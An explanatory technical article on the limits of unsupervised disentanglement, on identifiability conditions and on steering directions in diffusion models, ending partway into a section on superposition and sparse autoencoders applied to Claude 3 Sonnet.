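In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unlabelled data alone can't provide such a guarantee. They showed that for any two or more independent factors $z$ that have a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, but every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$.

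An invented generator of discs shows how this can happen. Its factors are brightness $z_1$ and size $z_2$, which are independent and follow the standard bell curve, with 0 as the average. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives new coordinates:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

A disc with brightness 2 and average size, $z=(2,0)$, now has $u=(1.41,-1.41)$. Each new coordinate has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The density of a pair of independent standard bell curves depends only on the squared distance from the centre, which the rotation preserves. For this disc, it is 2² + 0² = 4 before the rotation and 1.41² + (−1.41)² = 4 after it, up to rounding. So $u$ has the same distribution as $z$.

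Another generator could take $u$ as its latent vector and undo the rotation before drawing, using $z_1=(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2=(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$. It would draw the same discs with the same probabilities. But if a user raised $u_1$ from 1.41 to 2.41, the brightness would go from 2 to 2.71 and the size from 0 to 0.71. Nobody can tell from unlabelled discs, however many, which generator has the "true" factors, and any representation a method learns from them must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two.

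A plain rotation would be noticeable if the factors were uniformly distributed, since it would turn a square of points into a diamond. The proof avoids this by transforming each factor to have a Gaussian distribution, rotating, and transforming back. The resulting map is curved, so the decoder has to be flexible enough to compensate for it. With a purely linear decoder, independent factors are recoverable as long as at most one of them is Gaussian, which is the classical result of independent component analysis (ICA). Hyvärinen and Pajunen had proved in 1999 that independent factors cannot, in general, be recovered from nonlinear mixtures. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction of latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other.

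The theorem rules out a guarantee of disentanglement that holds for arbitrary generative models, and it rules out confirming success from the distribution of the images alone. A disentangled model can still exist, and training on unlabelled data can find it, so the common summary "unsupervised disentanglement is impossible" is too strong. The architecture or the penalty may make training favour one of two generators that fit the data equally well, and real images may have a structure that matches this bias. Locatello and colleagues make this point themselves. Their proof covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

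The theorem doesn't rule out control either. In the rotated generator, adding (0.71, −0.71) to $u$ raises the brightness by 1 without changing the size, so the control for brightness is now a direction instead of a single coordinate. (With a curved map, the right direction would change from place to place.) People who move along directions and look at the pictures, as GANSpace users do, have information that the theorem's assumptions exclude, and so do people with an attribute classifier.

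### Twelve thousand trained models

Real methods might still work well because of their built-in biases. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, at six penalty strengths each. They trained each setting with 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. All had the same architecture and ten latent coordinates. The datasets contained simple pictures with known factors. One was the hearts, ovals and squares, three were versions of it with random colours or backgrounds, and the other three showed cars, toys and coloured 3D shapes.

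They scored the models on six disentanglement metrics. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A model with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting because of its seed, and no method was consistently best.

This matters more because developers can't easily recognise the good runs. Every metric requires the true factors, and quantities measurable without labels, such as the reconstruction error, didn't reliably track the scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the settings on a labelled dataset and using them on another. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials when judged by the same metric, and in 54.9%, hardly better than chance, when the metric changed too. Even when only the random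 seed changed, the figure was 80.7%.

The penalties made the sampled latent vectors less correlated, but researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions.

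High disentanglement scores didn't reliably predict usefulness. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the true factors from the latent vectors. On the hearts, ovals and squares, higher scores on five of the six metrics went with higher accuracy, but on several other datasets they didn't. Advocates of disentanglement had also expected classifiers to need fewer examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues divided the accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000, and higher disentanglement scores did not reliably raise this ratio. They warn against reading too much into this, since few of the models were well disentangled. The evidence about control is even weaker, because recovering factors from an image is a different task from moving a slider and judging what changes.

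### Assumptions that single out the factors

A class of models is identifiable if any two models in it that produce the same data have the same factors, except that the factors may be reordered and each may be stretched separately. Every reply to the theorem adds information or restricts the class until it is identifiable or nearly so.

Labels are the most direct remedy. If only the angle of rotation were unknown for the disc generator, a single disc with known brightness and size would be enough to determine it. A few labels help less with curved maps, because a curved map can match the true factors at every labelled disc and still differ from them in between. Labels can also help to choose among trained models, and Higgins and colleagues suggested using a small labelled subset to set β. Both uses require someone to have identified the factor beforehand.

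Paired examples can help separate a factor without naming it. Suppose the developer knows that two discs have the same brightness. In the original coordinates they differ only in $z_2$, but in the rotated ones they differ in both $u_1$ and $u_2$, so a method that looks for a coordinate that stays fixed when a factor is shared will favor the original coordinates. Locatello and colleagues recommended using such grouped images, and also video, where successive frames give information about what changes and what stays the same. This approach assumes that the factors vary separately across pairs, so it would not separate brightness from size if the two always changed together.

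An auxiliary variable is something recorded alongside each image, such as the time or place of the photograph. Call it $s$. Identifiable VAEs, which Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in 2020, assume that the factors are independent once $s$ is known:

$$p(z\mid s)=\prod_i p(z_i\mid s)$$

Suppose that at night the discs' brightness has a variance of only 0.25, while size keeps its variance of 1. The rotated coordinates then have a covariance of (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 at night, which shows that they aren't the true factors. Knowing the time wouldn't help if the distributions were the same day and night. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) therefore lists sufficient variability as a condition alongside independence. According to *Time Series Domain Adaptation via Latent Invariant Causal Mechanism* (2025), several such proofs need 2n + 1 auxiliary values for n factors, or 21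 for ten factors.

Other results restrict the decoder. Its Jacobian records how strongly each pixel responds to a small change in each factor. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) describes earlier work in which a sparse Jacobian, with each factor affecting only some of the pixels, makes the factors identifiable without auxiliary variables or statistical independence. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) unifies several related conditions, including decoders that add up separately drawn parts. Such conditions suit scenes of separate objects better than factors such as lighting, which changes nearly every pixel. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) reports that both sufficient changes and structural sparsity are hard to meet in real-world data.

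Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replace sparsity with orthogonality:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top}\frac{\partial x}{\partial z_j}=0\qquad(i\neq j)$$

The pixel changes caused by two factors must be orthogonal, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero. Let $a$ be the list of pixel changes from a small increase in brightness and $b$ the list for size, and suppose they are orthogonal. For the rotated coordinates, the sum is $(\lVert b\rVert^2-\lVert a\rVert^2)/2$, so the condition excludes the rotation unless brightness and size change the picture equally strongly. Because of this exception, Simon and colleagues also need the familiar condition for independent factors, that at most one is Gaussian.

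They also prove identifiability for dependent factors, if each factor has a bounded range and every combination of values can occur. Altitude and temperature are correlated but still qualify, since a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. High cheekbones and smiling, which caused problems in StyleGAN, seem less likely to qualify. Both proofs also require technical conditions on the decoder's smoothness and on how its directions may vary.

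Simon and colleagues tested this on 720 normalizing flows, which are networks that can be run backwards exactly. Flows trained without the orthogonality penalty fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Adding the penalty often let them recover the factors almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent. The data were synthetic and built to satisfy the assumptions, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that photographs satisfy those assumptions. The results also don't contradict the impossibility theorem, which applies when there are no such assumptions, although Simon and colleagues present them as a challenge to it.

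Their work also offers an explanation of why VAEs disentangle at all. An ordinary encoder outputs a variance for each coordinate but no covariances between them. Suppose that, given an image, the uncertainty about a disc's brightness has variance 0.01 and the uncertainty about its size has variance 0.25. In the rotated coordinates, each variance is 0.13 and the covariance is 0.12. The encoder can't represent that covariance, so training favours the unrotated solution.

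To test this, Simon and colleagues gave β-VAEs a more flexible encoder distribution, which removes the restriction. On a standard disentanglement score with a maximum of 1, the average over ten seeds fell from 0.19 to 0.10 for the hearts, ovals and squares, and from 0.53 to 0.18 for coloured 3D shapes. The scores fell as predicted, although the change may have affected training in other ways too. The β-VAEs that scored 0.19 got 82% on the pair-based test of Higgins and colleagues, so a model's apparent success depends a lot on the metric. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) suggests that current disentanglement results may be artefacts of a poor Bayesian approximation. The two accounts are compatible, since a simplification that makes the encoder less accurate may also pick out the axes.

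### Language models and diffusion models

Today's large generators are not small VAEs, but the same question arises for their internal representations. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, studied models that predict the next token. They assume that text arises from discrete concepts, that a text and its next token nearly determine these concepts, and that training has matched the true token probabilities. Under these and some further conditions, the model's representation of a text $x$ is approximately

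$$f(x)\approx A\,[\log p(c=c_i\mid x)]_i+b$$

where $c_i$ runs over all possible combinations of concept values, and $A$ and $b$ are constant. This helps to explain why linear probes can often detect a concept in a language model. But the matrix $A$ is unknown and may mix the concepts much as the rotation mixed brightness and size. A researcher with labels can search for the direction of a given concept. Without labels, something else has to single out the directions.

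Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity to distinguish the original coordinates from rotated ones. If most discs differed from the average in only one factor, the original coordinates would be mostly zeros and the rotated ones would not. For the disc with brightness 2, the absolute values of the coordinates add up to 2 before the rotation and 2.83 after it, so a penalty on that sum favours the original. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery of the true features under extreme sparsity, when more than one feature is hardly ever active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) extends identifiability to superposition, where a representation has more features than dimensions. Its conditions include a limit on how many features are active in any one data point, and at least as many data points as features.

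It is unclear whether the sparse autoencoders used in practice meet such conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the learned directions must not be too similar to each other, and that researchers have a poor understanding of whether this holds. It also argues that the usual encoder is too simple to find the sparse solutions the theory covers. Training sparse autoencoders repeatedly on the same model can indeed produce different features.

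*Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?* (Wang, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) analyses how diffusion models can separate content from style, such as the words of a recording from the speaker's voice. The model receives the style as a label and learns a code for the rest. If content and style are independent and some smoothness conditions hold, a training objective that limits the information in the code makes the code nearly independent of style.

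Even so, changing the style can alter the content. Suppose speakers A and B each say "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. A code could be 0 when A says "yes" or B says "no", and 1 otherwise. The code reveals nothing about who is speaking, and together with the speaker's identity it determines the word. But if a user keeps the code at 0 and switches the speaker from A to B, "yes" turns into "no". Wang and colleagues call this content distortion. To address it, they make altered copies of each recording, with the same words in a different voice, and train the model to reconstruct the original from the copy's code. This requires developers to already have a way of changing the voice without changing the words.

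## Diffusion models: steering an image made over many steps

Unlike a GAN or a VAE, a diffusion model has no compact latent vector for a user to edit. It starts with noise as large as the finished image, which is 196,608 numbers for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) describes the latent space of a GAN or VAE as a coordinate system for the images the model can make, and contrasts it with the noise space of a diffusion model, which is not low-dimensional.

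If the sampling rule adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the image and could in principle serve as the latent vector. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* that blending two starting noises gives a smooth series of images between the two results. Targeted edits are much harder this way. According to Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, adjusting the starting noise until the image matches a text description leads to distorted images or the wrong change.

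Editing during generation is also difficult. An early change passes through the same network dozens or hundreds of times, and later steps may amplify or remove it. The effect of a change depends on when it is made, since the early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail.

### The denoising update

During training, a noisy image $x_t$ is a mixture of a clean image $x_0$ and random noise $n$:

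$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,n$$

The number $\alpha_t$ is close to 0 at the noisiest step, $t=T$, and reaches 1 for the clean image at $t=0$. To generate an image, the model counts down from $T$. At each step, the network receives $x_t$ and outputs $\epsilon_t$, its estimate of the noise. A widely used sampling rule called DDIM then computes the next, slightly cleaner image:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\underbrace{\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}}_{P_t}\;+\;\underbrace{\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_t}_{D_t}\;+\;\sigma_t z_t$$

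$P_t$ is the model's current guess at the finished image, made by subtracting the estimated noise and rescaling. $D_t$ puts most of that noise back, because the early guesses are blurry and take further steps to improve. The last term adds fresh random noise $z_t$, and setting $\sigma_t=0$ removes it.

Removing the random term also lets developers run the rule backwards, from a photograph to a starting noise that reproduces it almost exactly. This is an advantage over GANs, where the internal values that reproduced a photograph best were the hardest to edit.

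### Why a shifted noise estimate nearly cancels out

Suppose a researcher adds a shift $\Delta\epsilon$ to the noise estimate, hoping to make a face smile. The shift enters both $P_t$ and $D_t$, with opposite signs. At a step where $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 0.505, a shift of 1 in one pixel changes the $P_t$ term by −0.711 (the square root of 0.505) and the $D_t$ term by +0.704 (the square root of 0.495). The pixel changes by only −0.007. In general, with $\sigma_t=0$ and $\beta_t=1-\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}$, the change is

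$$\Delta x_{t-1}=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t}-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\;\Delta\epsilon$$

which is close to zero because $\beta_t$ is small at every step. Kwon and colleagues therefore proposed an asymmetric update, which uses the shifted estimate in $P_t$ and the original one in $D_t$. In the example, the pixel now changes by −0.711, about a hundred times as much.

Their proof covers only a single step, but small changes can accumulate. Shifts of the same sign at a hundred such steps would add up to about −0.7 even with the ordinary update. Kwon and colleagues illustrated the cancellation with random shifts, which left the image almost identical, but random shifts may partly average out, unlike consistent ones. Haas and colleagues applied their edits to both terms and still changed attributes such as age and smiling. They found that the asymmetric update amplifies an edit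 but isn't required, and leaving it out avoids running the network a second time at every step.

The cancellation also depends on taking many small steps. If a model goes from noise to the finished image in one step, then $\alpha_{t-1}=1$ and $D_t$ is zero, so nothing cancels the shift.

### The semantic space in the bottleneck

Even with the asymmetric update, Kwon and colleagues found that the noise estimate was a poor place to intervene. A shift optimised on one face distorted other faces. They got better results by changing the bottleneck of the U-Net, its deepest layer, where the network has shrunk the image the most. For 256-pixel images, the bottleneck activation $h_t$ was a grid of 8 by 8 positions with 512 channels, or 32,768 numbers at each step.

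They chose this layer partly because it has the lowest resolution and receives no direct input from the skip connections that carry detail across the U-Net, and partly because other layers worked less well in tests. Shifting activations in the first six layers hardly changed the image. The layers next to the bottleneck gave the desired edits but were difficult to tune, and most later layers gave severe artefacts.

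To find a shift for an attribute, they used CLIP, a pair of networks that encode images and texts as vectors in a shared space. The difference between the vectors for "smiling face" and "face" gives a text direction $\Delta T$. The difference between the vectors for the edited and original images gives an image direction $\Delta I$. Training minimises

$$1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}$$

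plus a penalty on changes to the predicted image. The diffusion model stays frozen. Optimising a separate shift for every step was slow, so Kwon and colleagues trained a small network to output the shift from $h_t$ and the step number. This took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards with 1,000 images.

The edit ran only while the image's high-level content was not yet settled. With steps numbered from 1,000 down to 0, the smile edit ran until step 513. The model then denoised normally, and from step 167 onwards it added fresh noise at each step to improve the quality. Larger changes needed longer editing. The edit ran until step 446 to turn a photograph into a Pixar-style character, and until step 321 to turn one into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait.

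The shifts transferred well between images. A smile shift optimised on one face also made other faces smile, and the average shift from 20 faces worked almost as well as a face's own shift. Doubling a shift strengthened the attribute, and reversing it weakened the attribute, though training had included only the positive direction. Shifts for different attributes could be added together.

Transfer across steps was more limited. Kwon and colleagues averaged the smile shifts over images and steps into one vector and added it at every editing step. The results were nearly the same as with the original shifts, with slight differences in places such as the hair. The average matched less well for changes that took the image outside the training data, such as the Pixar style. The shifts for individual steps also moved further from the average as denoising went on. The evidence that one direction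 works at every step is therefore strongest for attributes found in the training data, in roughly the first half of the process.

Kwon and colleagues compared their method with DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each attribute. They scored both methods on how well the change in the image matched the change in the text, with a maximum of 1, and on how closely the regions a segmentation network found in the edited image matched those in the original.

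| Edit | Match with text, bottleneck | Match with text, DiffusionCLIP | Regions preserved, bottleneck | Regions preserved, DiffusionCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.921 | 0.813 | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Sad | 0.964 | 0.760 | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| Tanned | 0.991 | 0.888 | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Pixar style | 0.956 | 0.811 | 76.5% | 89.9% |
| Neanderthal | 0.805 | 0.661 | 79.0% | 81.2% |

The bottleneck edits match the text better but preserve less of the picture. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lost consistency to desirable changes of shape, which is reasonable when turning a face into a Pixar character but not when adding a tan, which shouldn't change the face's shape. They also trained the shifts to maximise nearly the same quantity as the text score, so their user study is more independent evidence. Eighty participants preferred the bottleneck edits overall in 95% of comparisons for ordinary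 face attributes, 63% for unfamiliar styles and 77% for churches. Neither test measured whether a smile edit also changed the person's apparent age or gender, as Wu and colleagues did with classifiers for StyleGAN.

The bottleneck holds only some of the information about an image. Haas and colleagues generated two faces, then swapped their bottleneck activations at every step while keeping the noise fixed. High-level properties such as gender switched between the images, but the backgrounds didn't change. This fits a limitation Kwon and colleagues noticed in their own edits, which changed the main object but seldom the surroundings or overall style. On a model trained on ImageNet, a varied collection of images of everyday objects, they also found that a single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange had different latents, so they had to gather similar images before learning a direction.

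Later researchers still use the bottleneck. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses it to guide generation towards an artist's style, and reports that the activations for different artists form separate clusters at every noise level it tested. The clusters show that style can be detected at all those levels, but not that one shift produces it at all of them. *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) stresses that the semantic space changes from step to step and has no decoder that turns a point directly into a picture. It therefore averages several images of a concept by bringing their whole denoising sequences together instead of averaging one activation from each.

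### Directions from the Jacobian

The smile shift requires someone to ask for a smile, but two papers by overlapping groups describe ways to find directions without naming attributes. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) searched for the small changes to the noisy image $x$ that most alter the bottleneck activation $h$. The Jacobian matrix, $J=\partial h/\partial x$, records how each number in the bottleneck responds to each pixel. They find the direction $v$ of length 1 that makes $\lVert Jv\rVert$ as large as possible, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on.

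A model with two pixels and two bottleneck units shows the idea. Let

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Brightening both pixels equally, by a total distance of 1, moves the activation by 3. Brightening one and darkening the other equally, over the same total distance, moves it by only 1, so the direction in which both pixels brighten ranks first. For a real network, the full matrix is too large to compute, so Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, approximated the leading directions by repeated multiplication. To edit a photograph, they ran the sampling rule backwards to get its starting noise, denoised it to a chosen step, shifted the noisy image once and let the model finish denoising.

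The choice of step had a large effect on what an edit changed. Edits at the noisiest step, $T$, changed hair colour, age or species, while edits around the middle changed make-up, wrinkles or facial expression. The directions likewise went from broad patterns across the image at the beginning to fine detail later.

Directions also transferred less well between images at later steps. At step $T$, the leading directions for different images overlapped strongly, and Park and colleagues could average them into global directions that aged or rotated any face. At 0.6$T$, directions taken from one image no longer gave satisfactory edits in another. These results agree with those of Kwon and colleagues more than they first appear to, since that group also applied its bottleneck shifts mostly in the early steps.

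Some directions found by the Jacobian method changed more than one attribute. One that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, and one that lengthened hair also turned a man into a woman. Both papers explain this by the training photographs, in which few women have beards and few men have long hair. But a direction can also combine attributes that the model can generate separately, as with grey hair in StyleGAN, and neither paper tested for this. People also had to look at the edited images to name the directions, and neither paper measured side effects separately for each attribute.

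Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that denoises a compressed version of the image, yielded fewer meaningful directions, and some of them changed the image abruptly as the edit got stronger. The global directions also worked only within one prompt.

Haas and colleagues computed a different Jacobian, which records how the network's output responds to the bottleneck. It gave them more localized edits, such as closing the eyes or raising the eyebrows, and these transferred to other faces. They also ran PCA on the bottleneck activations, as GANSpace had done for GANs, and found directions for pose, smiling, gender and age. Park and colleagues had also tried PCA, on a version of the bottleneck summed over positions, and reported severe distortion and entanglement. Haas and colleagues used the whole bottleneck and ran PCA separately at each step, which may explain the disagreement, but both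 groups judged the results by eye.

### Prompt-to-Prompt and where each word acts

Changing one word of a prompt often changes the whole picture. Adding "white" before "dog" can change the dog's shape, even with the same starting noise. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady et al., 2022) showed that intervening in cross-attention, the layers through which the text influences the image, can prevent much of this.

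In a cross-attention layer, each position in the image computes a query vector, and each token of the prompt supplies a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares queries with keys to get a table of weights:

$$M=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The rows of $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys, $d$ is their dimension, and the softmax makes the weights for each position add up to 1. The layer outputs $MV$, where the rows of $V$ are the value vectors, so each position receives a weighted average of the values. The column of $M$ for one token is a map of where that token acts. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the map for "bear" has high weights where the bear is.

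To change "a big red bicycle" into "a big red car", the method works as follows:

1. Start two generations from the same noise, one for each prompt.
2. At each step, run the network on the bicycle image and save its attention maps.
3. Run the network on the car image, but replace its maps with the saved ones. Keep the values from the car prompt.
4. After a chosen step, stop replacing the maps and let the car image use its own.

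Suppose a position where the wheel will appear has an attention weight of 0.7 on "bicycle". After "car" replaces "bicycle", the position applies that same weight to the value for "car". The car then appears where the bicycle was, in the same composition.

When to stop replacing the maps matters because bicycles and cars have different shapes. Hertz and colleagues showed this in a series of images made with one word of the prompt changed. If they replaced no maps, the new image might not keep the original composition. If they replaced the maps at every step, the model produced a bicycle instead of the requested car. Stopping partway keeps the composition, which forms in the early steps, and lets the later steps adapt the geometry.

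The same maps allow other edits. When a user adds a phrase such as "children's drawing of" to the prompt, the method copies the maps only for the words that both prompts share. To make a ball more or less fluffy, it multiplies the map for "fluffy" by a number between −2 and 2, so the user can adjust the strength of the word's effect without any training.

These experiments show that the attention maps help cause the layout as well as detect it, because copying the maps also copies the layout. The experiments don't give researchers a feature for "car" to examine, because the meaning still comes from the prompt. The method also depends on accurate maps. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that high attention in irrelevant regions often degrades an edit, and describes a later method that uses the maps to prevent this over-editing.

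### Sliders made of small weight changes

*Concept Sliders* (2023) changes the model's weights instead of its activations. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a compact correction to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+\mu BA$$

For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and a correction of rank 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, so training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The original weights stay fixed. The user moves the slider by changing $\mu$, which can be negative.

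A developer can define a slider with text. According to *FreeSliders* (2025), the network with the adapter learns to match a target built from the original network's noise estimates. For an age slider, the target is essentially the estimate for "person", shifted by the difference between the estimates for "old person" and "young person". Once the adapter reproduces this shift, the user can adjust age without putting "old" or "young" in the prompt.

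Some properties are hard to name, so *Concept Sliders* also learns from pairs of images, with $x^A$ before the change and $x^B$ after it. It minimises

$$\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_-}(x^A_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2+\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_+}(x^B_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that the developer added, and $\theta_-$ and $\theta_+$ are the weights with the adapter at a negative and a positive setting. The negative setting learns to denoise the "before" images and the positive one the "after" images, so the adapter comes to represent the difference between them. An artist can define a slider with a small set of drawings this way. *Concept Sliders* used the same procedure to transfer controls from StyleGAN into a diffusion model.

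This loss has no term that keeps other attributes fixed. If the smiling "after" picture in every pair is also brighter, the slider can learn to brighten the image as well. The developer therefore has to choose pairs that differ only in the intended way, much as Locatello and colleagues' paired examples needed factors that vary separately.

Here too, a user can limit side effects by generating the first steps with the original weights and switching the slider on once the layout is in place. The slider then has little influence on large shapes. *CASL* (2026), which uses Concept Sliders as a baseline on Stable Diffusion 1.4, switches them on halfway through the 1,000 noise levels to preserve the original image.

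SliderSpace (2025) makes sliders without anyone choosing the attributes beforehand. It starts with a single prompt, looks for the main ways the model's images for that prompt vary, and trains a low-rank adapter for each. As with GANSpace, which found latent directions in a similar way, someone still has to look at the images to say what each slider changes. Like the strength sliders for editing models, both kinds of slider give control without identifying a feature.

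### What carries over to current models

The bottleneck and Prompt-to-Prompt experiments all used U-Nets. The bottleneck result is the hardest to apply to transformers, because a transformer-based denoiser doesn't shrink the image to a single deepest layer. Researchers are still extending the method on U-Nets. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), for example, builds on the three-phase asymmetric update. The Jacobian can be computed for any layer of any network, but Park and colleagues relied on the bottleneck's roughly linear geometry and left open whether transformers have a layer with the same property.

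Prompt-to-Prompt needs attention weights that link image positions to words. Some transformers process text and image tokens in the same attention layers and have no separate cross-attention. The method may still work on these models. Hertz and colleagues used Imagen, which already had some mixed layers, and in those layers they changed only the attention weights that referred to text.

Sliders carry over most easily, since any network with weight matrices can take a low-rank correction. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) applies the idea to a recent image-editing model. This model predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy image, instead of the noise. The method trains a small adapter for a single operation, then runs the model with the adapter at equal positive and negative strengths to extract a direction in the velocity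 predictions. The sign of the adapter's weight determines whether the lights in a scene are on or off.

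## Claude 3 Sonnet: sparse features and the Golden Gate Bridge experiment

Researchers can shift an image generator's latent vector or bottleneck activation and look at the resulting picture. A language model has no single latent vector or U-Net bottleneck, and its neurons rarely match one concept each. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore looked for directions instead of neurons. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, released in March 2024, into millions of features. When they turned up one of these features while Sonnet was writing, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

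### Three features in two dimensions

The method assumes that the network stores its features in superposition, with overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks so small that they could choose the true features themselves. Each network compresses a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter list $h$, then tries to recover the original:

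$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants called biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose there are three features but $h$ has only two numbers. One solution is to place the directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads off a feature by multiplying $h$ by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. If only A is active, with strength 1, then $h$ = (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two −0.5 readings are interference from A. ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative, so the network recovers the input exactly.

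If A and B are both active, $h$ = (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network outputs A and B at half their true strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel out, $h$ is (0, 0), and the network outputs only zeros.

The alternative to this arrangement is to give A and B a dimension each and drop C, which causes an error whenever C is active. Which option is better depends on how often features are active together. The table compares the two, assuming that features occur independently, have strength 1 when active, and have no bias.

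| Each feature is active in | Two or more are active in | Average squared error, three overlapping features | Average squared error, C dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.03% of inputs | 0.00015 | 0.01 |
| 50% of inputs | 50% of inputs | 0.56 | 0.50 |

For rare features, overlapping reduces the error by a factor of more than 60. For common ones, it's better to drop C.

The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained followed this pattern. One had to store 20 features of unequal importance in 5 dimensions. When all the features were active all the time, it stored only the 5 most important. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Larger networks also arranged features in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Without the ReLU, storing features in overlapping directions never helped, because nothing removed the interference.

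A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles, so any two features can interfere with each other much less than in the triangle. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what their results implied for real networks, and researchers still disagree about how well superposition describes those networks. Interference may also affect the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this a central issue for anyone who wants to explain how a model behaves in general, not just on one example.

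### Building a sparse autoencoder

If a layer stores features in superposition, researchers need to recover the features' directions and strengths from recorded activations, without labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate two-layer network, does this.

The encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature in the dictionary from the activation $x$:

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

The decoder multiplies each feature's decoder direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant vector $b^{\text{dec}}$:

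$$\hat{x}=b^{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Training then minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every active feature, so the SAE learns to use only a few for each activation. The penalty includes the length of each feature's decoder direction because otherwise it could be shrunk by making all the strengths tiny and all the directions long.

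As an example, take A, B and C as the decoder directions and use the same vectors in the encoder, with a bias of −0.2 for each feature. (A real SAE learns the encoder and decoder separately.) Let $\lambda$ be 0.4 and $b^{\text{dec}}$ zero. For the activation (2, 0.3), the encoder gives

- A: 2 − 0.2 = 1.8
- B: −1 + 0.26 − 0.2 = −0.94, which becomes 0
- C: −1 − 0.26 − 0.2 = −1.46, which becomes 0

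The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, and the loss is 0.85.

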